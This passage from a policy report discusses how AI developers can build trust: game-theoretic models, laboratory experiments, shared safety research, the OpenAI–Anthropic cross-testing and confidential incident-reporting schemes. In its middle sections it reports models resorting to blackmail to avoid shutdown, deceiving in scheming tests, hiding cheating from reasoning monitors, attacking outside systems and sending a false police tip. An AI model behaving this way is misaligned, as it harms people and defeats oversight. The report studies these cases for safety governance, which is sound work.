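| 0.25 | 1.33 times | About 8 |
| 0.30 | 1.11 times | 22 |
| 0.90 | 0.37 times | Impossible |

At a weight of 0.25, raising the stakes by slightly less than a third each time makes the cheat strike in the first round. The honest developer's expected loss in that round is only 0.05, and it can trust any partner that does not cheat in that round. If each round lasts three months, however, eight raises take two years, which is a long time in AI. No rising schedule works for a cheat with a weight of 0.9, because the stakes would have to shrink each round to make it strike in the first.

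A good record on small matters therefore does little to rule out a patient cheat. It still helps, because some cheats are impatient. If more than a third of cheats are exposed during the trial, trust in the partners that pass rises from 0.5 to above the threshold of 0.6. But AI companies have spent heavily for years in the hope of later rewards, which suggests they may be patient.

The economist Joel Watson is more optimistic in *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). He shows that two partners who both want lasting cooperation can reach it by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. The difference is that his partners have no last round. Without one, even a selfish developer is a good partner if it is patient. A developer with a weight *d* above 1/3 would rather keep cooperating, because 2 in every round for ever is worth 2/(1 − *d*), which is more than a single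 payoff of 3. At a weight of 0.9, it is worth 20.

AI developers have a lasting reason to protect their reputations if they expect to keep competing indefinitely. But a company that expects a single breakthrough to give it a permanent lead has reason to behave well only until then. Some people in the field expect such a breakthrough, so a good record should reassure partners less as that breakthrough appears to get closer.

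Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, extend the theory to partners who are tempted to different degrees. A manager chooses how large a project to give a worker, who may carry it out or betray her. She raises the stakes gradually so that different kinds of untrustworthy worker betray her at different times. She may want to change her plan as she learns more, but a cheat who expects her to speed up after a few good rounds will wait to betray her on a larger project. An alliance would probably do best to fix the pace in advance and keep to it even after a good start.

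### Experiments on raising the stakes

The simplest test leaves out the temptation to cheat. In *One Step at a Time*, Nikolov (2015) registered a laboratory experiment with 256 people at Renmin University of China in Beijing. In each round, every member of a group paid either a set amount or nothing, and the payments earned a return only if everyone paid. Nobody could profit by withholding their own payment while others paid, so the players faced a trust dilemma.

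All groups played the last six of twelve rounds at the same high stakes, but their first six rounds differed. Everyone paid in the final round in only 16.7 per cent of the groups that had played at high stakes from the start, 33.3 per cent of those that had spent six rounds at low stakes and then jumped, and 61.1 per cent of those whose stakes had risen a little each round. Starting at low stakes therefore helped much less without intermediate steps. When the experimenters then mixed the players into new groups, those who had experienced the gradual rise were 12.2 percentage points more likely to pay at first, but they became less likely to pay when their new partners did not.

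*Building rational cooperation on their own* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2018) describes an experiment in which pairs played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game where a player earns more in a round by cheating. Each player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total stakes were fixed and split between the rounds. Pairs earned most with about a third of the total in the first round, as Andreoni and Samuelson had found earlier when a computer set the split. They earned less when the first round's share was smaller still. With very little at stake, even people who meant to cheat later cooperated in the first round, so their cooperation was a weaker sign of what they would do in the second.

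The new version let the players propose the division themselves. The share who tended to put less than half into the first round rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six of twenty. In the second half of the experiment, pairs with a fairly even division of their own earned about 19 per cent more than pairs given the same division by the computer. Proposing such a division may have signalled good intentions, which could be a reason for the members of an alliance to draw up their own schedule. But the people who chose even divisions may already have been more cooperative.

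Starting small can also do harm. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) had 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz play in pairs. The sender decided how far to trust the receiver, who then either repaid the trust or kept the money. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another. In one version senders could offer low, medium or high trust, and in the other only high trust or none. One receiver in eight was a computer that always repaid.

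In the basic game, pairs achieved 33 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation when senders could start small, and 46 per cent in the all-or-nothing version, where they couldn't. Many receivers would have repaid high trust straight away, so starting small wasted rounds. Receivers also tended to repay high trust more often in the all-or-nothing version, possibly because people feel less obliged to behave well when they see that others are testing them.

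The result reversed when trust was scarce. In another pair of games, the senders gained less from cooperation, and three of the eight receivers were computers that always kept the money. When senders could not start small, most refused to risk high trust, and pairs achieved only 1 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 13 per cent when they could. In two intermediate cases, the difference was not statistically significant.

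Kartal and colleagues also observed people cooperating when stakes were low so that they could cheat when stakes were higher. In the first round of the basic game, human receivers repaid low trust 59 per cent of the time but high trust only 24 per cent of the time. Many explained afterwards that they had imitated the honest computer in the hope that the sender would trust them with more. An alliance could make the same mistake as those senders if it used its members' record on benchmarks to predict their conduct during a pause.

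The participants were students playing for about 33 euros each with anonymous partners, whereas rival labs know who they are dealing with. Still, the experiment suggests starting small when the alternative is no cooperation at all. Developers that already trust one another enough for an important agreement should go ahead with it.

A trial can also show whether a partner is able to keep its promises. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers that place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to find out whether it could handle a large one. Competence is harder to fake than goodwill. A developer that can't produce a usable incident report during a trial would probably fail in an emergency too, however good its intentions.

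### Making the first move alone

When relations are too poor for both sides to agree to a trial, one side can start alone. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for this, with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, and called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side states publicly that it wants to reduce tension. It announces a small concession, carries it out on the promised date whether or not the other side has responded, and invites the other to do something similar. If the other side does, the next concession is larger, but no concession may leave the first side defenceless. If the other side takes advantage, the first retaliates to about the same degree and then tries again.

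Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, tested GRIT in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each faced one of four programmed opponents. One followed GRIT, announcing its moves truthfully and sometimes retaliating. Another used its announcements to deceive, and a third copied the other side's last move and sent no messages. GRIT drew the most cooperation from both groups and individuals. In a further experiment with 96 people, the opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds and then either carried on or switched to GRIT. People cooperated more after the switch, even when they moved second and could have exploited a concession without risk.

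The method seems to require retaliation. In another experiment, an opponent made a series of honest promises to cooperate but did not retaliate when people exploited those promises. People who had earlier seen the opponent retaliate were more cooperative at first, but the effect wore off, presumably because they learned that they could now exploit the opponent safely.

A leading lab could use the method without waiting for an alliance. It might announce that it will publish incident reports in a standard format for six months, and invite others to do the same. Amodei has remarked that Anthropic could admit outside evaluators unilaterally, which also fits the method. Retaliation is more awkward for a developer than for a player in an experiment. A developer can reasonably stop sharing information with a rival that gives nothing back, but if it retaliates by cutting its own safety testing,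 it endangers the public.

### Signals that a cheat would avoid

A concession that gives up almost nothing is easy to make, but others can easily dismiss it. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. American officials called the move propaganda because the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that larger concessions eventually changed Western minds. Under a 1987 treaty the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles in exchange for 846 American ones. It then withdrew from Afghanistan, announced that it would cut its forces by half a million troops, and in 1989 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall.

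Kydd calls such acts costly signals, meaning acts that a trustworthy party is willing to take and an untrustworthy one would avoid. A Soviet Union that still planned to dominate Europe would not have given up Eastern Europe to look friendly.

The payoffs used above show what size of signal would work. Suppose a signal wins a developer its partner's full trust. A cheat gains 3 from that trust, once, while an honest developer gains 2 in every round, or 10 over five rounds. If sending the signal takes 4 from either developer's payoff, the honest developer still gains 6 over five rounds and the cheat loses 1. In a single round the honest developer would gain only 2, so a signal can separate them only if it takes more from the cheat. For example, letting in outside evaluators might take 1 from a careful developer in staff time, but 4 from a careless one because the evaluators would expose it.

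Unlike a gradual rise in stakes, a signal of this kind can immediately expose even a patient cheat. But it must be an act the partner would not have taken anyway. Some scholars think economic decline forced the Soviet Union to retreat, in which case its concessions were weaker evidence of good intentions than they appeared. Likewise, a lab that delays a model because it has run out of computing power shows its rivals nothing about its intentions.

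### When perfect compliance means little

If an alliance starts with a vocabulary and a reporting format, and every member keeps every promise for two years, that is no evidence that members would keep more demanding promises without penalties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* Other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think, because countries keep most of their treaties even though nobody punishes breaches. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that countries may keep these treaties because the treaties require little that they weren't going to do anyway. A deeper agreement gives its members more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger penalties.

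The objection applies especially to low-stakes issues, because organisers choose them for requiring little of participants. It is strongest if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and weaker if they are in a trust dilemma, where better information about one another may be enough for them to cooperate. The Montreal Protocol fits either view, since its commitments became more demanding with hardly any punishment, but it also threatened countries outside the agreement with trade restrictions.

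Critics of this objection, such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that countries often break treaties because the terms are ambiguous or the countries lack the means to comply. Early work on vocabulary and reporting would help with both problems, but it would not stop a developer that understands its promise and expects to gain by breaking it.

Companies may also stop at the easy issues and point to them when governments propose regulation. An organiser can make this harder by recording what each developer does before an agreement takes effect. If five of six members already publish a safety policy, a promise to publish one changes only one company's behaviour, even if all six keep it.

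## Sharing safety research openly

A developer can publish its safety research without waiting for anyone to sign an agreement. Everyone can then use it, including developers that don't belong to an alliance. This could encourage outside developers to join one by making safety easier to achieve, by showing that the publisher means well, or by getting researchers at different companies used to working together.

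### What would have to be true

In the simplest case, published research saves careful developers work. In the earlier example, mutual care was worth 2, a careful developer lost 3 to a cheat, and the trust threshold was 0.6. If published research saves a careful developer 1 unit of work, mutual care is worth 3, the loss shrinks to 2, and the threshold falls to 0.4, although nobody has become more trustworthy. If this were happening, outside developers would be running tests or adding safeguards they used to do without. Downloads and citations are weak evidence of this, because a firm that replaces its own test with a free one saves money but may be no safer.

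Publishing safety research shows good faith only if an untrustworthy developer would avoid doing it. A careless lab would happily publish a flattering comparison with its rivals, so outsiders can't judge a lab's good faith from one. They learn more when a lab reports failures its customers didn't know about, or gives away methods it could have kept for itself, and keeps doing so when its results get worse. For publishing to build trust, outsiders would also have to think better of the lab afterwards, which an organiser could check by asking them before and after publication.

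Working relationships are harder to build through papers, because people can read each other's work without ever meeting. Researchers who have run an experiment together know whom to call when something goes wrong and have seen how the other side handles an awkward result. If the same people worked together again, especially after a quarrel between their employers, that would be good evidence of a working relationship.

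### What developers can share

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists forms of cooperation, from exchanging safety methods to pooling computing power. These forms differ widely in how much they help a small developer and in their capability spillover. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| What a developer shares | Use to a small developer | Capability spillover |
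|---|---|---|
| Findings | High when the advice is cheap to follow | Usually low |
| Failure reports | High | Low, though attackers may learn from them |
| Test suites | High if working code comes with them | Low to moderate |
| Training methods | High | Often high |
| Access to models | Moderate, since testing takes staff | High |
| Computing power | Very high | Very high unless the giver controls its use |

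Access to a model has a high spillover because a tester from a rival developer could put thousands of questions to it and train a cheaper model on the answers, which is called distillation. Small developers lack computing power most of all, and Felstead argues that pooling it would stop them from neglecting safety because they lack resources. But they could also use the shared chips to train more capable models. A leading lab could avoid this by running their safety tests on its own machines and sending back the results.

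Failure reports can help people with no connection to the developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published preliminary findings so that defenders could see what such models can now do. Common Dreams quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanking OpenAI for its collaboration, though other reactions were mixed. Hugging Face was already investigating, so OpenAI probably could not have kept the attack quiet for long. The disclosure was therefore more useful as a warning than as a sign of good faith. Developers may be more willing to report less public failures confidentially.

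### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early account of the trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished openness about safety measures from other kinds, such as openness about source code and scientific results. A developer with a long lead can use part of it to work on safety. If everyone publishes their code and scientific results, leads shrink, and a developer that pauses to work on safety may be overtaken. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures was better because whoever builds the most advanced system can then use the best precautions available.

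Suppose a lab is twelve months ahead of its rivals and needs six months of safety work before a release. Shared research that cuts the work to two months helps the lab, unless it also lets rivals close the gap to one month. In that case, the lab can't finish even the shorter work before they catch up.

Bostrom's distinction is hard to apply when a safety method also improves the product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way of training AI systems on human judgements, which they saw partly as safety work. People compare two attempts at a task, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Critics can say that it sped up the race, defenders can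 say that nearly every developer adopted it, and both are probably right. This is awkward for an organiser, because outsiders are likely to be most interested in the safety methods that also improve capabilities the most.

A safety method can speed up a model's deployment even if it adds nothing to the model's abilities. Robert Trager and colleagues examined this problem in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022). When safety becomes easier to achieve, a developer may pursue more performance, and the result can be less safe than before. For instance, a developer might make one release a year, with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident. If a new method halved that chance and the developer then felt confident enough to make three releases a year, its yearly risk would rise to about 3 per cent.

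Labs still have reason to share safety research. In the trust example, sharing lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 by saving careful developers 1 unit. Capability spillover makes a cheating rival more dangerous, but it cancels this benefit only if it adds 2.5 units to a careful developer's loss when a rival cheats. Most findings and tests probably fall well short of that, though some training methods may not.

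### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Each lab reached the other's models through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses. This gave testers the models' answers but not their trained parameters or training data. Both labs relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI did not offer GPT-5, which was still unreleased according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Some of Anthropic's tests required writing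 the first words of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

OpenAI concentrated on four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** A model should follow its developer's rules even when a user tries to talk it out of them. The Claude models did best here, slightly ahead of o3. In one test, which involved keeping a password secret, o3 and both Claude models had perfect scores.
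- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI took 60 forbidden requests and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models resisted most of them but were weakest when a request asked how people had done something "in the past".
- **Made-up facts.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions. The OpenAI reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.
- **Scheming.** In scenarios that tempted a model to deceive, o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least. Opus 4 did worse with its written reasoning switched on than with it off.

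Anthropic spent more of its effort on long simulated conversations in unusual situations. For one part of the work, an AI investigator ran 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. A summary of Anthropic's *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* describes GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini as much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with misuse, including drug synthesis and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up endorsing the delusions of simulated users. Every model would resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down when given a clear opportunity and a strong enough motive. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned overall than its own Opus 4.

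The scores are a poor basis for ranking the two companies. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to grade the conversations, and most of its tests used a format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. OpenAI's automatic grader for jailbreaks misjudged every model, but misjudged Claude more often because it tended to mark a tactful refusal as a failure. When OpenAI's staff read the answers themselves, they concluded that most of the gap between Claude and their own reasoning models came from the grader's errors.

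That correction is some of the better evidence of good faith in the exercise, since OpenAI could have left a number that favoured it uncorrected. Each company also published results in which the other did better. This was a smaller concession than it might seem, because each knew the other was about to publish anyway. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by then, and it mentions several times in its report how much better the new model is.

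OpenAI found the exercise valuable partly because Anthropic had thought of situations that OpenAI had not, such as how a model behaves when it comes across wrongdoing by its user's employer. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but noted that common formats and software would make the next round easier.

### Why the labs have not repeated it

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. It accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated, and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. The researchers seem to have stayed on good terms despite the dispute.

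They were not enough to produce a second exercise. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses in each other's models, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. It would have covered only models already on sale, and each side would have promised not to keep the other's data, reducing the risk of distillation. The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped them for unknown reasons (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*).

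Ehsan suspects that fear of liability keeps labs from letting rivals test their models. If a rival warns a lab in writing about a danger and the lab releases the model anyway, an injured customer could use the warning as evidence in court. The first lab to accept such tests takes on a risk that labs staying out avoid. If this guess is right, better relations between researchers won't solve the problem, but a neutral tester or a rule that applied to every developer might. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI are still discussing whether it should run tests itself, according to 李.

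In October 2025, Anthropic also released Petri, a free tool in which AI agents invent situations for a model and look for bad behaviour. Anthropic has since used it to test models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Anyone with access to a model can run such tests without partnering with its developer or negotiating a contract, although ordinary customers must test with the usual safeguards in place.

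### A warning about written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can read it for signs of bad intentions. In July 2025 about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) that developers could easily lose this ability. A model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to leave the incriminating parts out. Newer designs might also reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. The researchers asked developers to measure how well they can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the result, and consider it when deciding how to train and release models.

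They could point to an experiment from a few months earlier. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had trained a model on programming tasks, and it sometimes wrote that it would cheat. When the researchers penalised it for such thoughts, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

A developer could cause the same result by accident. Suppose it penalises a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model may then mention its shortcuts less often while taking just as many. If the developer monitored only the written reasoning, it would conclude that the penalty was working.

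The result of OpenAI's experiment is close to ideal for sharing. A firm with two safety researchers can check whether its own penalties reach the reasoning without special equipment, and sharing the result does almost nothing to advance capabilities. Following the advice doesn't make written reasoning fully reliable, and Korbak and colleagues accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

The labs have drifted towards the danger despite agreeing on a warning about it. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI says it did not intend this and that the model is not thinking in some hidden form instead. If so, a developer can lose part of what the paper was meant to protect without deciding to.

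### Who uses the published work

Outside developers and researchers have used some of what the leading labs publish. In 2022 Anthropic described constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of written principles. Two years later Hugging Face applied it to an open-weight model made by Mistral and published the code. It also trained a version to imitate the cheeky style of xAI's chatbot, Grok, which showed that the method works with quite different principles. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported results on several public safety tests, including one based on a collection of attacks that Anthropic had released. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the first users of Petri.

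AI developers also use safety research from outsiders. For example, OpenAI based its jailbreak test for the Claude models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark from academic researchers. An alliance that shares its research with outsiders but doesn't consider theirs would miss such contributions.

Outside developers do therefore use the published work, but this doesn't show that they have become more careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, in which reviewers grade companies on safety, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and others might grade differently. But DeepSeek failed even though it had run the public tests. Tests can reveal a model's weaknesses, but free research does little to reduce the burden of fixing them, which may include delaying a release.

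There is even less evidence for the other two effects. No survey has measured whether outside developers trust the leading labs more because of what they publish. The best-documented working relations are between OpenAI and Anthropic, where many staff had already worked together.

### Publishing at once, after a delay, or to members only

An alliance can decide how widely to share each piece of work. The main considerations are what an attacker or rival could do with it and whether developers can fix the problem it describes.

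| Choice | Suitable for | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Training mistakes, general findings, ordinary test suites | Rivals benefit without giving anything back |
| Publish after a delay | New jailbreaks and other weaknesses that developers can fix | Outside developers stay exposed unless someone warns them |
| Share with members only | Tests with dangerous content, details of defences against theft | Outsiders can neither use the work nor check it |

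Security researchers have long delayed publishing software flaws to give makers time to fix them. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives them 90 days before publishing the details. The same approach suits a jailbreak that affects several companies' models, provided that the advance warning goes to outside developers as well as members. It works less well for open-weight models, because their makers can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

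Sharing research only with members gives developers a reason to join, but it may raise questions of competition law. An alliance could make immediate publication the default and require any member that wants to withhold something to give a reason and a date for reconsidering. Otherwise, temporary secrecy is likely to become permanent, because nobody has a strong reason to end it.

An organiser should also watch for members that appear to share research openly but publish only what suits them. One sign is a run of publications in which the publisher's newest model always does well. Another is a lab that admits failures only in models it has already replaced, which does it little harm. The organiser could count how many of each member's last ten safety publications reported a problem in a model then on sale. A count of zero might mean that the models are excellent, but more likely the member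 is choosing what to publish.

Work that nobody uses is easier to detect. A test suite may go unused because it needs too much computing power or software that only its author has. If no outside developer has run it after a year, the organiser should ask a few developers why before paying for another suite. Lending one of them an engineer for a week might achieve more than another paper, and it would introduce people who had never met.

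## Setting up a confidential help channel

A confidential help channel lets a developer report a safety problem or ask for help privately. A developer that has just found something alarming in its own model needs advice about that model, often within days, and may not want customers or rivals to know about the problem. Published research is less useful here because it helps most with problems that have already been studied. An alliance can offer a channel even if its members barely trust one another, as long as they trust the people who run it.

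### Reporting, asking for help and whistleblowing

Incident reporting, requests for expert help and whistleblowing need different rules, though people often confuse them. A developer that reports an incident or a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not) wants to help others avoid the same mistake. The report can usually wait a few days, and its lesson should reach as many people as possible. A developer that asks for expert help has a problem it hasn't solved yet. It needs an answer before it releases the model, and only the few people who can help have to know. In whistleblowing, an employee bypasses the employer to report a concern and needs protection, mostly from the employer.

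One service can handle both reports and requests for help, because a request often turns into a report once the problem is solved. Whistleblowing needs separate staff and a separate address. If employees could use the same service to accuse their company, managers would have good reason to keep everyone away from it.

Incident reports matter because testing before release misses a lot. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on how people use a model and appear only after release. Reports of near misses may be even more useful, because nobody outside the company would otherwise hear about them. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, points out that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news.

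Hearing about one failure can lead companies to find others, as happened in the summer of 2026. Ten days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, SiliconANGLE reports, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The companies already had the evidence but seem not to have known to look for it.

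### Why a small developer stays silent

The most serious obstacle is probably liability. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. The best protection is a law that keeps such reports out of court. Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can report errors to specialised safety organisations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those reports, though they can still obtain their medical records. An alliance can't give itself this protection, but it can limit what it writes down. A developer's lawyer can also hire the expert so that the advice may count as confidential legal work, though courts don't always accept this.

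A developer may also fear for its reputation. The channel's staff can remove names from whatever they circulate and let the developer check the text for clues to its identity. Keeping information from rivals is harder, because they can learn from a request for help that a new model exists, what it can do and when it will come out. The people who answer requests should therefore work for a neutral host, and engineers from a rival should see a case only if the developer agrees.

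Some developers stay silent because they lack staff. A firm with two safety researchers and no in-house lawyer won't fill in a 30-page form in the week before a release, but it might call if the host wrote up the case and paid for the expert.

These obstacles add up. Suppose a developer thinks its problem has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm that would cost the company 50, and that expert help would cut the chance to 2 per cent. Help is then worth 0.08 × 50, or 4. Asking takes staff time worth 1, and a leak would cost 30. If the probability of a leak is *l*, the developer gains by asking when

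4 − 1 − 30*l* > 0, that is, when *l* < 0.10.

Now suppose the record of the request adds 100 to what the company has to pay in court if the harm still happens. At a 2 per cent chance of harm, the expected cost is 2, so the developer asks for help only if *l* is below about 0.033. Without legal protection, the channel has to be three times as secure for the developer to make the same request.

No protection will persuade a developer to ask for help if it expects other people to bear most of the harm. If the developer would lose only 10 instead of 50, help is worth 0.8 to it, which is less than the staff time. A confidential channel can only make it safer for a developer to act on worries it already has.

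### How aviation gets pilots to report mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme the next year. Many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began to receive the reports instead. Most proposals for AI cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as their model.

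A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove names and employers, make dates and times vaguer, and send back the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name. The reporter keeps the strip as proof of filing, and NASA keeps no copy of it. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. Other reports go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter.

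The legal protection is narrower than immunity, though people often call it that. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people with another recent violation, and it doesn't stop a passenger from suing. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

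*What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), by the AI company TinyFish, reports that aviation's confidential reporting system has received over a million reports without once revealing a reporter's identity. By the late 2010s it was receiving about 100,000 a year. This is good evidence that people will report their mistakes to a neutral body that protects them, although some pilots probably file mainly to get the penalty waiver.

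The effect on accidents is much less certain. NASA's alerts have led airports and the FAA to fix particular hazards, such as confusing charts and runway markings. But flying has also become safer because of better engines, better training and instruments that warn of high ground, and researchers have no similar country that lacked all of these to use as a comparison. The database can't even show how common a hazard is, because people choose which events to report.

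### Why AI developers are harder to protect

A report can identify a developer without naming it when few developers use the channel. Suppose only 20 developers can use an AI channel, and it circulates a report about "a developer of an open-weight coding model, due for release this month". Eight of the 20 might publish open-weight models, three of those might specialise in coding, and one of those three might have a release due this month. Every rival would know which developer it was. A pilot who reports a mistake is harder to identify because there are several hundred thousand pilots.

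The host could remove details from a description until it fits at least five developers, and only then circulate it. It could also wait several months, or combine similar cases. Each of these makes the lesson less useful, especially when the cause is a training method that only one company uses.

Competition is also more direct among AI developers than among airlines. An airline gains no passengers by learning how another airline's pilot misread a chart, but a report on a dangerous ability in an AI model may show a rival how to build it. A regulator's offer to waive penalties would also do less to encourage reports, because AI developers in the United States have no equivalent of a pilot's licence to lose, and much of what they fear comes from private lawsuits.

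One advantage of small numbers is that an analyst could investigate every report. Twenty developers with ten near misses each a year would produce at most 200.

Another aviation programme is a closer match because its members are competing companies. Since 2007, American airlines have pooled flight data and safety reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. An airline can compare its record with the combined record of the others but can't look up a particular rival's. AI developers could do the same with, for example, the number of times their agents tried to leave a test environment, once they agreed on how to count these attempts.

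### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched after the attack on Hugging Face, published a draft plan for a channel called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the plan. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's system as an example to learn from.

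The process starts when an AI system gets into somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), so a developer that thought its model was attacking a simulation would still have to report the attack. This rules out the most obvious excuse after the summer's incidents, several of which began as tests.

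The member next preserves the evidence, including the prompts, a record of each step the agent took, the tools it used, and its permissions and passwords. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compares the software that surrounds an agent and records its actions to an aircraft's flight recorder. The member then has a series of deadlines, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe:

| Deadline | What the member does |
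|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells any organisation that the incident affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers if there is a credible chance that their data got out |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, the law and the investigation allow |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs |

SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur at several organisations and recommend ways to prevent them. They might also publish tests, rules for detecting attacks, and settings that others can copy. The draft recommends independent governance, so that no single company controls the findings, and the same process for open and proprietary systems.

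A reporting deadline that runs from discovery doesn't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed two months later, in late September, and told the police in early October, according to Hoefer. An alliance could ask members to state how long they took to detect each incident as well as how long they then took to report it.

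A more basic weakness is that SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that come forward. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the evidence that a member had preserved for SAFE. The alliance hopes that security staff will share anyway, since they already exchange information about attacks, but it is easier to share details of a criminal's attack than of an attack by one's own product. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", although he was speaking for one of the plan's sponsors within days of its publication.

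Publication after 30 days may also deter small developers, since a firm that reported a near miss under SAFE might soon have to explain it to its customers. NASA never asks pilots to publish anything. An organiser could fix the problem by requiring public reports only when an incident affected someone outside the company.

The request for comments seems to have produced little so far. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as open for comment in early September, and there has been no news of an adopted version since. Even a finished SAFE might miss many of the most important cases unless OpenAI, Anthropic and Google join the alliance.

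### Other places to report a problem

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 already lets its members warn one another in confidence. As Felstead notes, the public knows very little about how it works. Outsiders can't tell how many reports members exchange or whether these include near misses. The secrecy probably helps the six member companies speak freely, since they are rivals. But the agreement covers only those six, which need outside expertise less than other developers do.

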